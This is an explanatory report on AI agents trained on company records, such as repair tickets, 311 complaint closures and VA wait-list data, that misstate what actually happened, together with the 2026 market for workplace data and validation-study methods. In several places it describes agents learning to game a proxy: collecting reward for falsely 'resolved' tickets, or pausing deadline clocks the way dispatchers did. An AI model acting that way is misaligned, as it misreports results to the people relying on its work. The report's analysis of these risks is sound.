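# AI agents trained on company records that do not match what happened

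## How company records become training data for agents

Operational records are the entries that people and machines make in a company's systems during work, such as a closed repair ticket, a status code on an order, or the scan of a parcel at a door. AI laboratories, and companies that want software to take over office work, use these records to train AI agents. Some of the records are wrong, often because managers use them to judge the people who write them. An agent trained on such records may learn something other than how to do the work.

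Suppose a tenant tells a repair desk that the boiler keeps losing pressure. A technician tops up the water, sees the pressure rise and marks the ticket "resolved" without fixing the leak. Three days later the radiators are cold again, and the tenant either calls the desk, which opens a new ticket, or buys a fan heater instead. In both cases the first ticket stays "resolved", and anyone who later counts the desk's successes will include it.

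A *record* is an entry in an operational system indicating that something happened, such as the closure of that ticket. The *true outcome* is what actually happened, in this case that the boiler still leaks. A *false closure* is a ticket or job marked "resolved" although nobody fixed the problem.

The desk and its round figures are invented. Its database holds 100,000 tickets, 80,000 marked "resolved" and 20,000 marked "unresolved". For 12,000 of the tickets marked "resolved", the fault remains. For 1,000 of those marked "unresolved", the fault has gone, perhaps because the tenant tightened a valve and told nobody. The database shows how many tickets have each status, but not how many of those statuses are wrong.

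An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. At the repair desk, it might read the tenant's message, look up the boiler's history, book a technician, order a part and set the status. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs first trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Public text contains few step-by-step examples of a dispatcher's work, so developers want the dispatcher's records.

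They can use those records in two main kinds of training. *Imitation learning* trains a model to produce the actions found in past records. Each example pairs a situation (roughly, what was on the dispatcher's screen) with the action the dispatcher took. The model gives every possible action a probability, and training adjusts the model so that the dispatcher's action becomes more probable. In the usual version, the model receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the dispatcher's action. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. It does not take into account whether the boiler worked afterwards.

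*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent on its own attempts at a task. The agent tries the task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the method's appeal is that the agent can find ways of working that no dispatcher ever used. But someone has to write the scoring rule and base it on some fact about the attempt. At a repair desk, the easiest fact to check is the ticket's status.

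### The routes from record to agent

A record can reach an agent by at least five routes, and the same ticket may serve on several of them.

The most direct way to train an agent on company records is to have it copy the actions they record. 凤凰网's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, gives an example from an IT department. A ticket notes that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause in the chat program Slack, an email gives the final solution, and the code-hosting service GitHub holds the change to the software. The people involved were handling an ordinary fault, but an agent developer can use the four records together as a tutorial. It is a good tutorial if somebody checked that the employee could log in again. If the ticket was marked "resolved" while the fault remained, the agent learns to do the same.

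Records also serve as outcome labels, which are the answers a model learns to predict. The repair desk might train a model to estimate the chance that a top-up, rather than a new valve, will fix a loss of pressure, and let the agent check that estimate before it books a technician. Closing a job as fixed when the repair failed raises the model's estimate that the same repair will work next time.

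In reinforcement learning, the reward can come from company records. The developer may score an attempt by the ticket's status, or train a second model on old tickets to predict whether the attempt would have ended in "resolved" and use the prediction as the score. Either way, the agent gets full reward for a false closure, such as a ticket marked "resolved" while the boiler still leaks.

A less obvious use of company records is to build a simulated workplace. A developer copies a company's mailboxes, chat channels and ticket queue, fills them with real material and lets the agent practise there, where its mistakes don't affect customers. Surge AI, a data company, buys workplace data to build what it calls "reinforcement-learning gyms", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). If the builder takes the simulation's outcomes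 from old tickets, any ticket that was closed without the problem being fixed makes the simulation treat a failed repair as a success. For example, if a ticket about a leak was closed after someone topped up the water, the agent can learn that topping up the water fixes leaks.

Finally, an agent may read records as text while it works, without being trained on them. It searches the desk's old tickets for cases like the current one and uses what it finds. A false closure then acts as a precedent. If a ticket says that a top-up "resolved" the last loss of pressure, the agent proposes another top-up. Employers have begun to shape what their staff write for this kind of use. Workers are under growing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information, according to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026).

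The routes differ in how hard it is to undo the damage. If a company finds a ticket wrongly marked as closed among the records its agent consults, it can correct the ticket, and the agent's next search will find the correction. But if the model was trained on that ticket, the error has already influenced its parameters, and correcting the database won't change the model until someone retrains it.

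### The market for workplace data

A company that trains an agent on its own tickets can at least ask its staff what the tickets mean. In 2026 a trade in company records developed, and the buyers usually can't ask the people who wrote them.

Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) reports on an investigation by The Information, a technology publication that interviewed about 20 founders, data brokers and financial advisers. They said demand had surged for internal chats, emails, video call recordings and code change histories as agents take on customer service, invoice checking and clinical trial management. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy through intermediaries. One intermediary, Protege, said its transactions totaled $30 million in 2025 and at least $100 million so far in 2026. The parties do not disclose most deals, so the published prices may not be typical.

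Defunct startups were among the first sellers. A failed company's Slack archives, emails and source code typically sell for between $10,000 and $100,000, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which cites Forbes. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds companies down for their founders, began offering data sales in April 2026. By October its platform had handled more than 150 deals, and 47% of its business included a sale of code or data, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. One client, Keelan Miskell, sold the code of a closed crypto startup for about $25,000 and was still waiting for a further sum, probably around $15,000, for what the company had kept in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that SpaceX had discussed buying the customer records of dead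 startups to train its model Grok.

Startups that have not shut down also receive offers for their records. Eight days after the AI company Warmly announced its sale to the software firm HubSpot, its chief executive received an email from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI labs. Mercor wanted Warmly's Slack chats, meeting transcripts, files, code history and Asana task records. The top offer was $300,000, according to 凤凰网. Financial News reports that the chief executive received four such offers and refused them all.

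The largest known sale of company records was from Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction in August with a $10 million bid, against Mercor's $7.5 million, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). For studying false records, the operational files matter more than the 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages that the press emphasized. EcomCrew's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines’ Internal Data for $10 Million to Train AI* lists some of these files from the court filings. They cover more than 763,000 flights, 5 million crew pairings (the sequences of flights that a crew works together), 1.2 million fuel slips and the purchase of 787,452 parts. Each fuel slip is a record in the sense used here, because somebody entered a quantity that may differ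 from what was in the tank.

The flight attendants' union objected to the sale on privacy grounds, and Google accepted tighter terms. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and a federal judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Google will not receive employees' medical data, drug test results, identity documents, or safety and disciplinary records. It may not try to re-identify anyone, and an independent assessor will review the de-identified files.

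Removing disciplinary files and employees' names is a sensible way to protect staff, but it makes false records harder to identify. A disciplinary file is one of the few places where a company writes down that an employee falsified an entry. Unless the firm that scrubs the data replaces each name with a consistent code, the buyer cannot tell when one person wrote most of the doubtful entries.

Brokers have also turned to companies that are still in business. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes pitches that offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one email that mentioned a possible $2 million. The brokers asked for documents, emails, Slack messages and tickets. Stenlund's *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl* (2026), an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid, reports that some bidders give a company only 48 hours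 to accept.

Estimates of the market's size vary widely. Brokers cited more than $45 billion of spending by the laboratories on private data in pitches that WIRED reviewed. Stenlund quotes a Gartner forecast that annual spending on AI training data will grow from less than $1 billion in 2025 to nearly $6.5 billion in 2027. The two figures may not cover the same things or the same years, but Gartner's is the safer guide because the brokers are trying to sign deals.

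Little of what is known about how archives are priced concerns their accuracy. Stenlund writes that market participants told reporters an archive's value depends on factors including its size, its exclusivity and the kinds of work it covers, with law and accounting in particular demand. Nick Heiner, who runs the practice environments at Surge AI, looks for variety and depth of conversation, and says one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars together. The prices also leave little money for checking records, when verifying a single repair ticket requires someone to phone a tenant. If Google had paid its $10 million for Spirit's emails and chat messages alone, each would have cost less than two cents.

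The prices also do not show that the material works. No company has released tests that compare training on real workplace data with the alternatives, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America. Developers can instead have a model generate artificial examples, or pay experts to write tasks and grade the answers. The laboratories may have compared these methods privately, but nobody outside them knows how old Slack messages compare with either alternative. The laboratories' willingness to pay is some evidence that they expect a benefit, but no evidence of how many false closures are in the records they bought.

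### How a record and the true outcome come apart

The leaking boiler could have ended up with the status "resolved" in quite different ways.

The technician may have made an honest error. The gauge rose and the boiler fired, but a slow leak would not show in twenty minutes. Or there may have been two tickets for the same address, and the technician closed the wrong one. Honest errors can still be systematic. If a short visit can never reveal a slow leak, the desk's honest technicians will close nearly every slow leak as resolved, and a model trained on their records will learn that pattern.

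A ticket may also be marked "resolved" without anyone deciding that it was. Ticket systems commonly offer a setting that closes a ticket after a certain number of days without a reply from the customer. When the tenant with the fan heater does not reply in that time, the software enters "resolved". The setting treats silence as success, although one would expect silence both from satisfied tenants and from those who have given up.

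Third, the record may be correct but misread. The desk's manual may define "resolved" as "the technician has completed the visit". By that definition, the Tuesday closure is accurate, as is every other closure that followed a visit, but a developer may wrongly take "resolved" to mean that the boiler works. Parcel carriers' records can be misread in the same way if "delivered" covers a parcel left with a neighbour or in a locker. A difference of definition is the easiest kind of divergence to correct if the manual, or someone who used it, is still around, but the buyer of a defunct startup's archive may have neither.

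A technician may also falsify a record, entering "resolved" despite knowing that the boiler leaks, to meet a target or to get home. Falsification is not always easy to distinguish from honest error. A technician who suspects a leak might leave without looking for it because finding it would mean another hour's work. No one could prove that this was a lie, but over a year the habit may produce as many false closures as lying would.

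All four leave the same word in the same field, so a model given only the status cannot tell them apart. The rest of the entry often shows which is which. Automatic closures tend to carry the name of a system account and fall exactly seven or fourteen days after the last message. A technician's closure carries the technician's name, the time and perhaps a note ("topped up, monitor"), and the note contains more information about the boiler than the status does.

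## Finding out who writes each record and what they gain by it

Every column in the repair desk's database has its own writer, and some have several. A developer who knows how a value gets into a column can often predict which way it will be wrong before checking any tickets. The developer can usually learn most of this from the manual, the system's change history and a few days with the people who enter the data.

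### Six questions about a field

1. Who or what writes the value? It may be a technician, a dispatcher, the tenant or a piece of software.
2. At what moment? An arrival time entered at the door is more reliable than one entered from memory at six in the evening.
3. From what evidence? What counts is what the writer could have seen at that moment.
4. What depends on the value? Bonuses, invoices and deadlines are the obvious things to look for, but it may only be whether the writer gets to go home.
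5. Who can change the value later, and does the system keep the old one?
6. Who would notice an error, and could that person get the record corrected?

Suppose the repair desk promises to fix every fault within 48 hours. For three of its fields, the answers might look like this.

| Question | Status code "awaiting tenant" | Timestamp "arrived on site" | Closure "resolved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what writes it? | A dispatcher, from a menu | The technician, in a phone app | The technician, or the software after 14 days of silence |
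| When? | After a call that the tenant missed | At the door, or at the end of the shift for all the day's visits | Before leaving the house |
| From what evidence? | One unanswered call | The phone's clock, or memory | A gauge reading after twenty minutes |
| What depends on it? | It pauses the 48-hour clock | The desk's punctuality figure | It stops the clock and counts towards a bonus |
| Who can change it? | Any dispatcher; the old code disappears | A supervisor; the old time stays on file | Nobody; a returning fault opens a new ticket |
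| Who would notice an error? | The tenant, who cannot see the code | Hardly anyone | The tenant, days later |

The closure is the most dangerous of the three, because the technician gains by writing "resolved" and has only twenty minutes of evidence for it, and the one person who will discover the mistake can't edit the ticket. The status code is riskier than it looks, because an agent that imitates the dispatchers may learn to ring tenants once, while they are at work, and then pause the clock. The arrival time probably matters little unless the agent has to plan routes or predict how long a job takes.

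With forty columns and limited time, I would put the columns that will serve as labels or rewards first.

### What a target does to a record

The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in a 1976 paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to specific test questions, so the scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew and the teaching got worse.

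Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it to control something. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. People can cause this collapse without cheating, just by changing their behaviour in response to the policy.

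Because of Goodhart's law, a check of ticket accuracy may not hold after incentives change. If tickets marked "resolved" closely matched working boilers in 2022, and the desk introduced its bonus in 2023, the 2022 match is weak evidence that later tickets are accurate. The notes on the data should include the date of every new target, bonus and deadline, and the tickets from before and after each date need separate checks.

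People have an especially strong incentive to close tickets falsely when a status change stops the deadline clock. Suppose 100 boiler tickets arrive, each with a 48-hour deadline, and 10 are for slow leaks needing a part that takes four days to arrive. If the technicians are honest, they fix 90 boilers on time and miss the deadline on the other 10, so the manager sees a score of 90%. Suppose instead that they top up the 10 leaking boilers, order the parts and close the tickets. Six tenants call back a week later, each call opens a new ticket with a new 48-hour deadline, and the technicians fit the parts. The manager sees 106 tickets, all closed on time, and a score of 100%, although four tenants still have a leak.

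The false closures have hidden ten failures and added six successes, which an agent's developer would count as examples of good work.

### Parking complaints in New York

New York City's 311 service takes non-emergency complaints and passes those about illegal parking to the police. The officer who closes a complaint chooses a resolution such as "gone on arrival", "unnecessary" or "summons served". The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Finds Flaws and Makes Recommendations for Improvement* (2024) compared some of these closures with what happened in the street.

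Between August and November 2022, investigators filed six complaints about illegally parked vehicles, most of them displaying police permits, and stayed to watch. Police closed all six, four of them in under 20 minutes, and issued no summons. In three cases the investigators saw no police before the complaint was closed.

Four of the six closures carried the message that the police had responded and "took action to fix the condition". In one of those cases, an officer had phoned the car owners' commands but had not checked whether anyone moved the cars. In another, two officers got out, looked at a permit and left. The same officers drove past the third location without stopping, and at the fourth the investigators saw no officers and no cars being moved.

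Police closed a complaint about three cars on a pavement in the Bronx after ten minutes, with a message saying that they had responded and that action "was not necessary". A separate field on the internal form gave a reason that the message left out, which was that the cars belonged to officers working in the precinct. The switchboard operator who closed the complaint told investigators that they had contacted the owners instead of sending anyone.

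Six complaints are a small sample, as the department acknowledged, but the City Council's investigators had done the same with 50 complaints in 2021. Police marked all 50 as closed after a response. In 14 cases, nobody came. In the other 36 cases, officers drove past or stopped briefly without doing anything about the parking. Audacy's *NYPD ignoring placard abuse, falsifying enforcement* reports that three Council members, including the speaker, wrote to the police commissioner asking for an explanation. Streetsblog's *Amid Multiple Investigations NYPD Defends Its 311 Response at Council Hearing* (2021) reports that at a hearing that October, the police called such failures "anecdotal" and said they had disciplined officers.

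A later study, Ensari's *Eye in the Sky*, used cameras instead of an investigator on the pavement. Its image-recognition software spotted illegally parked vehicles on 21 public traffic cameras and automatically filed 558 complaints over five days. Police closed 291 of them (52%) while vehicles were still parked illegally, and reported 16 tickets.

That 52% may include true records, so it is not a rate of false closures. An officer might have come, looked and decided to let the driver off, in which case "action was not necessary" would accurately record a poor decision. The speed of the closures is stronger evidence that some records are false. About 9% took less than a minute, and the fastest took 14 seconds, according to Vital City's *Why Does the NYPD Ignore So Many Parking Complaints?*. That is too little time for a visit unless an officer happened to be standing beside the car.

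The Council's figure of 28% with no visit is the best one for the complaints it tested. But those complaints concerned permit misuse, where the offender is often a colleague or another city employee, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure to every parking complaint in the city, let alone noise complaints.

Officers seem to have gained time and peace with their colleagues by closing complaints. No report shows that they earned money from it. One officer told the Department of Investigation that emergency calls come first and that a patrol may get to only three to five 311 complaints in a shift. Another said that permit holders "need to get to work". The department as a whole also had an interest in closing complaints quickly. At the Council hearing, a deputy chief cited an hour's improvement in the typical time taken to close a parking complaint. Closing a complaint without a visit improves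 that figure as much as a quick visit does.

In October 2023 the police began a trial in three precincts in which traffic agents, rather than patrol officers, answered the parking complaints. By February 2024 summonses equaled 54%, 37% and 28% of complaints in those precincts, against about 18% under the usual system. The trial was too small and too short to establish how much of the difference came from the agents. Still, a developer who pooled these records without a column for the type of responder would mix two quite different ways of working under the same codes.

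The Department of Investigation recommended that officers supply an identification number, a photograph and a fuller explanation before closing a parking complaint. If a company has introduced a similar rule, closures made under it deserve more trust than older ones.

### Waiting lists at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In 2014, whistleblowers alleged that staff at the Phoenix hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) were hiding how long patients waited. The clock on a patient's wait started when someone made an entry, whereas the repair desk's clock stopped when someone changed a status.

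For an established patient, the wait ran from the "desired date", which the patient was supposed to choose without regard to which appointments were available. For a new patient, it ran from the day a scheduler created the appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list. The goal was 14 days. Schedulers therefore controlled the date from which the wait was counted, and managers judged them by its length.

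The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes how staff shortened recorded waits. Investigators interviewed 79 staff and asked 40 of the primary care schedulers and supervisors how they determined the desired date. Ten said they used the date the patient wanted. The other 30 started from the next opening or the doctor's availability, so a patient who accepted an appointment six weeks away could appear to have waited zero days. In the official data for 2013, 66% of established patients' primary care appointments had a wait of zero days.

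The wording "How do you fill in this field?" is worth copying because it lets people describe a routine. Ten of the 30 said that someone had taught them to do it that way. Asking "Do you falsify this field?" would probably have produced fewer answers.

Supervisors also circulated a report of appointments with waits over 14 days and told schedulers to correct them. Eleven of the 34 people familiar with the report said they had "fixed" the appointments or been told to. Seven described making a new appointment over the old one, with the same date and time but a later desired date. The system then erased the old dates without recording a cancellation.

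Of 55 staff whom investigators asked, 28 had printed out new patients' requests for appointments or received such printouts, and some kept them in a desk for days or weeks before entering the requests. Staff destroyed the printouts afterwards, so nobody could reconstruct those waits. By the final report, the inspectors had found more than 3,500 veterans who were waiting but were not on the official list.

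To measure the effect, inspectors drew statistical samples of completed appointments and searched the medical records for the earliest sign that each patient wanted care. The interim report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), gave the first result, for 226 new patients. Inspectors used later samples to test claims the hospital's director had made in a self-assessment.

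| Measure at Phoenix, 2013 | Hospital's figure | Inspectors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a new patient's first primary care appointment | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |
| Primary care appointments within 7 days of the desired date, June to August | 86% | 59% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August | 50% | 16% |

Even the inspectors' figures are probably too favourable, because the samples left out everyone who was still waiting. But at least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some care in the meantime, for instance in the emergency room.

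The rewards were modest. The director's rating brought a 1.5% pay rise and an award of $8,495, both of which the VA later rescinded, and primary care doctors' performance pay depended partly on how soon they had appointments free. A target can make records inaccurate even when little money depends on it, especially if it is impossible to meet honestly. A national audit by the VA itself concluded that the 14-day goal could not be met with the doctors available. In that audit, 13% of scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient asked for, and 76% of facilities had at least one such case, so dropping a few bad hospitals from a training set would not have removed the problem.

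One doctor at Phoenix had found the contradiction without an audit. Staff were supposed to use the waiting list only when they couldn't offer a new patient an appointment within 90 days. The list had over 1,000 people on it, yet half of new patients were reportedly getting appointments within 14 days. The doctor guessed that clerks were booking only the next month or so and leaving later slots empty. When the clerks began to work through the list more efficiently, the 14-day score fell from 50% to 35%. A developer who treated that score as the outcome would have wrongly concluded that the clerks' work had got worse.

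Software produced some of the suspicious entries. Schedulers had removed dead veterans from the waiting list and later saw them reappear, and an employee suspected that coworkers had changed the entries. The system's audit trail was switched off, so no one could tell. After the VA turned it on, inspectors traced seven such cases to an automatic routine that deleted any note of a death if the patient's main record lacked a date of death. One department was slow to enter those dates.

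The hospital closed other records in bulk. It was short of urologists, and on two days it closed 344 pending referrals without first working out how the patients would get care. Inspectors reviewed 115 of those patients and found that 68 never got a urology appointment. A few of the 68 had moved, died or no longer wanted one. The 47 who did get an appointment waited 167 days on average.

The VA removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts in 2014, but later audits still found wrong dates. Becker's Hospital Review's *Wait times identified in VA audit differ from official electronic data* describes a check of more than 1,400 appointments in one region, which ended in January 2017 and found that 36% of new patients' appointments involved waits of over 30 days, well above the VA's own figure. In another region, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Veteran Wait Time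 Data, Choice Access, and Consult Management*, published in March 2018, found that the share was 18%, compared with 10% in the scheduling system. For about 38% of new patients' appointments, staff had recorded the wrong date for when the clinician wanted the patient seen, which shortened the recorded waits by about 15 days.

By 2022, part of the problem was how the VA defined a wait. An audit that April found that two public VA websites measured waits from different dates, according to Government Executive's *Years After Scandal, the VA Is Still Reporting Misleading Medical Appointment Wait* (2022). One counted from the request for an appointment. The other, launched in 2017, counted new patients' waits from the day a scheduler booked the appointment. Phoenix staff had been able to postpone that date by leaving a printout in a drawer.

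### Defects in event logs

Some defects in records arise without any motive. Process mining is a branch of data analysis that reconstructs how an organization works from its event logs, the time-stamped lists of steps in each case. In a 2017 paper, Suriadi and colleagues catalogued eleven common defects in these logs, which they called event log imperfection patterns.

The most relevant problem here is batch entry through a form. A technician inspects a boiler at ten, fits a valve at eleven and tests the pressure at noon, then fills in one form at six and presses "save". The system records all three steps at 18:02. The log does not show whether the technician tested the pressure before or after fitting the valve, and an agent that learns from the order of steps may learn the order in which the software wrote them.

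Recorded times can also be wrong by a recognizable amount. Someone who types a date just after midnight may enter the previous day, and two systems may store the same moment in different time zones or date formats. Either can make a repair appear to come before the call that reported the fault.

Two branches may use different labels for the same thing, such as "fixed" and "completed", but these are easy to merge. A label that covers two different things is a worse problem. If "checked" can mean either a pressure test or a glance at the dial, nothing in the column separates them. A single job may also be spread over a phone system, a parts system and the ticket database, with no shared number to join the records. The ticket log then looks complete even though much of the work is recorded elsewhere.

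Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Event Logs to Governed Action* that software settings, employees' workarounds, incentives, missing documentation and strategic behaviour shape logs, so it is a mistake to treat them as neutral measurements. The same label may mean routine progress in one organization and a breach of the rules in another. They also expect the logs to change once agents begin to recommend actions, because workers will adapt to the agents.

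The paper is a research agenda and offers no measurements, but Phoenix is good evidence for its main claim. A cleaning script would have found very little wrong with an appointment that had a valid desired date, a valid appointment date and a wait of zero, even though the wrong person had chosen the desired date. Yang and colleagues want the representation of a log to show which labels are uncertain, which seems right, but somebody still has to ask the schedulers which labels those are.

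### Warning signs by field type

Each sign in this table is a reason to look more closely at a group of records, but most of the signs also have innocent explanations.

| Field type | Warning sign | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket closure | Closures bunch just before a deadline, or come sooner than anyone could have reached the address | Whether closing the ticket stops a clock, and whether anyone has to visit first |
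| Ticket closure | One user closes hundreds of tickets in a day | Whether it was a clean-up of the backlog, and what happened to the customers |
| Ticket closure | New tickets for the same address and fault soon after a closure | Whether the system can reopen a ticket or only start another |
| Status code | Heavy use of codes that pause the clock, especially late in a ticket's life | Who can select the code, and on what evidence |
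| Status code | One code sits beside notes that describe very different actions | What staff mean by the code, in each branch and period |
| Automatic timestamp | Several steps in one job share the same second | Whether one form saved them all together |
| Date typed by hand | Far too many waits of exactly zero, or a repair dated before its request | Who chooses the starting date, and whether they see the available slots first |
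| Free-text note | Identical wording across many jobs | Whether staff paste a template or software writes the note |
| Change history | Missing, switched off, or full of edits shortly before monthly reports | Who can overwrite a value, and whether the old one survives |
| Missing entry | Fewer cases than in a second system, or on paper | Where requests wait before anyone enters them |
| Any field with a target | A sudden improvement after a bonus or deadline begins | Whether the work changed or only the way people record it |

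## Measuring how often the records are wrong

Warning signs can help a developer decide where to look, but measuring how many tickets are false requires taking a sample and establishing what happened to each boiler. Epidemiologists have done similar checks, called *validation studies*, on hospital and insurance data for decades. Hospitals attach codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to each patient's stay, largely for billing, and a researcher who wants to count strokes from those codes needs to know how many of the patients with a stroke code actually had a stroke.

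### Planning the check

A validation study needs a *reference standard*, an independent source that the researchers treat as the truth. For diagnosis codes, this is most often the patient's medical chart. Other common choices are surveys of patients or doctors and clinical registries, according to *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement*, a 2015 reporting guideline. At the repair desk, a phone call to the tenant would be enough for most faults, though a visit with a pressure gauge would be better.

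The researchers also have to decide what counts as the outcome, and that decision can change the result more than any fault in the records. *Diagnostic accuracy in the Swedish national patient register* (Everhov, Frisell and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies of Sweden's register of hospital and specialist care. In one, 62% of the patients with a heart failure code had definite heart failure, and 94% had definite or probable heart failure. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 22% of patients met the strict definition and 93% met a broader one. At the desk, "fixed" could mean that the boiler worked when the technician left or that it still worked 14 days later. The agent's developer presumably wants the later test, and should write it down before anyone makes the first call.

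The checkers then draw tickets at random from both groups, because the "resolved" tickets include false closures and the "unresolved" ones include unnoticed repairs. The repair desk picks 400 of its 80,000 "resolved" tickets and 200 of its 20,000 "unresolved" ones. These 600 tickets are its *validation sample*.

Whoever makes the calls should not know which group a ticket came from. A caller who sees "resolved" on the screen is likely to ask "So it's all working now?", and a polite tenant may say yes. Callers should instead ask every tenant what the gauge reads today. Two people should also judge some of the same tickets separately. If they often disagree, the definition of "fixed" is probably too vague.

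Checking records takes time. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* reports that researchers in Alberta spent about an hour reviewing each of 4,008 hospital charts from 2003, which is roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Making 600 phone calls of fifteen minutes each would take that person about a month.

### The repair desk's error rates

The callers find that 60 of the 400 "resolved" tickets (15%) are false closures, and that 10 of the 200 "unresolved" tickets (5%) are for faults that are no longer present. Applying these percentages to the whole database gives the following table.

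| | Fault fixed | Fault not fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as "resolved" | 68,000 | 12,000 | 80,000 |
| Recorded as "unresolved" | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 69,000 | 31,000 | 100,000 |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of "resolved" tickets whose fault was fixed, 68,000 out of 80,000, or 85%. The *false positive rate* is the share of unfixed faults that the desk recorded as resolved, 12,000 out of 31,000, or 38.7%. The *false negative rate* is the share of fixed faults that the desk recorded as unresolved, 1,000 out of 69,000, or 1.4%.

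*Youden's index*, or J, is one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. Here it is 1 − 0.387 − 0.014, or about 0.60. A perfect record has a J of 1. If technicians wrote "resolved" equally often whether or not the boiler worked, J would be 0. If they wrote it more often after failed repairs than after successful ones, J would be negative.

Medical papers usually report how often records are right rather than how often they are wrong. *Sensitivity* is one minus the false negative rate (98.6% at the desk), and *specificity* is one minus the false positive rate (61.3%). They also give a *negative predictive value*, which at the desk is 95%, the share of "unresolved" tickets whose fault remained.

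The 12,000 false closures make up 15% of the 80,000 tickets marked "resolved" and 38.7% of the 31,000 faults that nobody fixed. The 15% matters more to a developer who wants to copy the desk's successes, because it is the share of those supposed successes that were failures. If the developer plans instead to reward an agent for reaching "resolved", the more important figure is the 38.7%, because it shows how often a failed job got that status.

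The 15% also depends on how difficult the repairs are. If technicians at a second branch with older boilers fixed only 40% of faults but recorded their work with the same two error rates, they would mark about 39,400 real repairs and 23,200 failures as "resolved" out of 100,000 tickets. False closures would then make up 37% of the "resolved" tickets.

These figures all come from samples, so they need confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For 60 false closures in 400 tickets, the Wilson method, which works well with small counts, gives a range of 11.8% to 18.8%. The false positive rate could plausibly be between 33% and 44%, and J between 0.54 and 0.66. The desk has learned that its records are informative but poor, and more calls would probably not change that judgement.

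The desk checked one in every 100 "unresolved" tickets but only one in every 200 "resolved" ones. Scaling each group back to its full size before dividing gives a false positive rate of 38.7%. Of the 250 unfixed faults the callers found, 60 had the status "resolved", so calculating the rate directly from the 600 checked tickets gives 24%, which is too low because "resolved" tickets are underrepresented.

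This error is called verification bias, and *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) shows how large it can be. In its example, a program labels 100 patients as having a disease and 1,000 as not having it, and reviewers check 50 charts from each group. They find 49 real cases in the first 50 charts and 3 in the second. Dividing 49 by 52 suggests that the program finds 94% of cases. But scaled up to the full groups, those counts become about 98 cases found and 60 missed, so the program finds 98 of 158, or 62%. The positive and negative predictive values need no such correction, because each is calculated within a single group.

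### Diagnosis codes against medical charts

A study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good model for developers. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023) compared billing codes with 10,334 medical charts from ten German hospitals. They sampled more of the stays likely to involve sepsis, then weighted the results to represent all patients. Trained physicians reviewed the charts in random order so that their growing experience would not favour one group. Before the main review, two physicians at each hospital independently judged 40 charts and mostly agreed.

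Only 34.4% of the patients with severe sepsis had a code for it, with an interval from 21.6% to 49.9%. Specificity was 99.8%, so only 0.2% of patients without severe sepsis were given the code, compared with a false positive rate of 38.7% at the repair desk. The positive predictive value was 83.3%, so about one code in six was wrong, which is close to the desk's 15%. Severe sepsis affected about 3% of patients, so even a tiny error rate among the other 97% produced a noticeable share of the codes. High specificity is therefore weak evidence that a code for something rare can be trusted.

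The missing codes had at least two causes. In half of the severe cases, the word "sepsis" appeared nowhere in the patient's records, and only 8% of those patients got the code. Where a doctor had written the word, 62% of patients got the code. Schwarzkopf and colleagues think payment rules probably explain the remaining gap, since a sepsis diagnosis often brings a German hospital no extra money. The repair desk's technicians, by contrast, record too many successes because they gain from them.

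The missing cases also differed from the coded ones. Among patients with a code for severe sepsis, 41.9% died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all patients who had the condition. A model trained only on the coded patients would learn from an unusually sick group.

Accuracy varied so much between hospitals that the codes could not be used to compare them. The best hospital coded 58.5% of its severe cases and the worst 10.7%. Hospitals' death rates from sepsis, adjusted for how ill their patients were, had almost no correlation (0.09) between the billing data and the charts. A company that ranks its branches by recorded success and trains an agent on the best ones could likewise pick the wrong branches.

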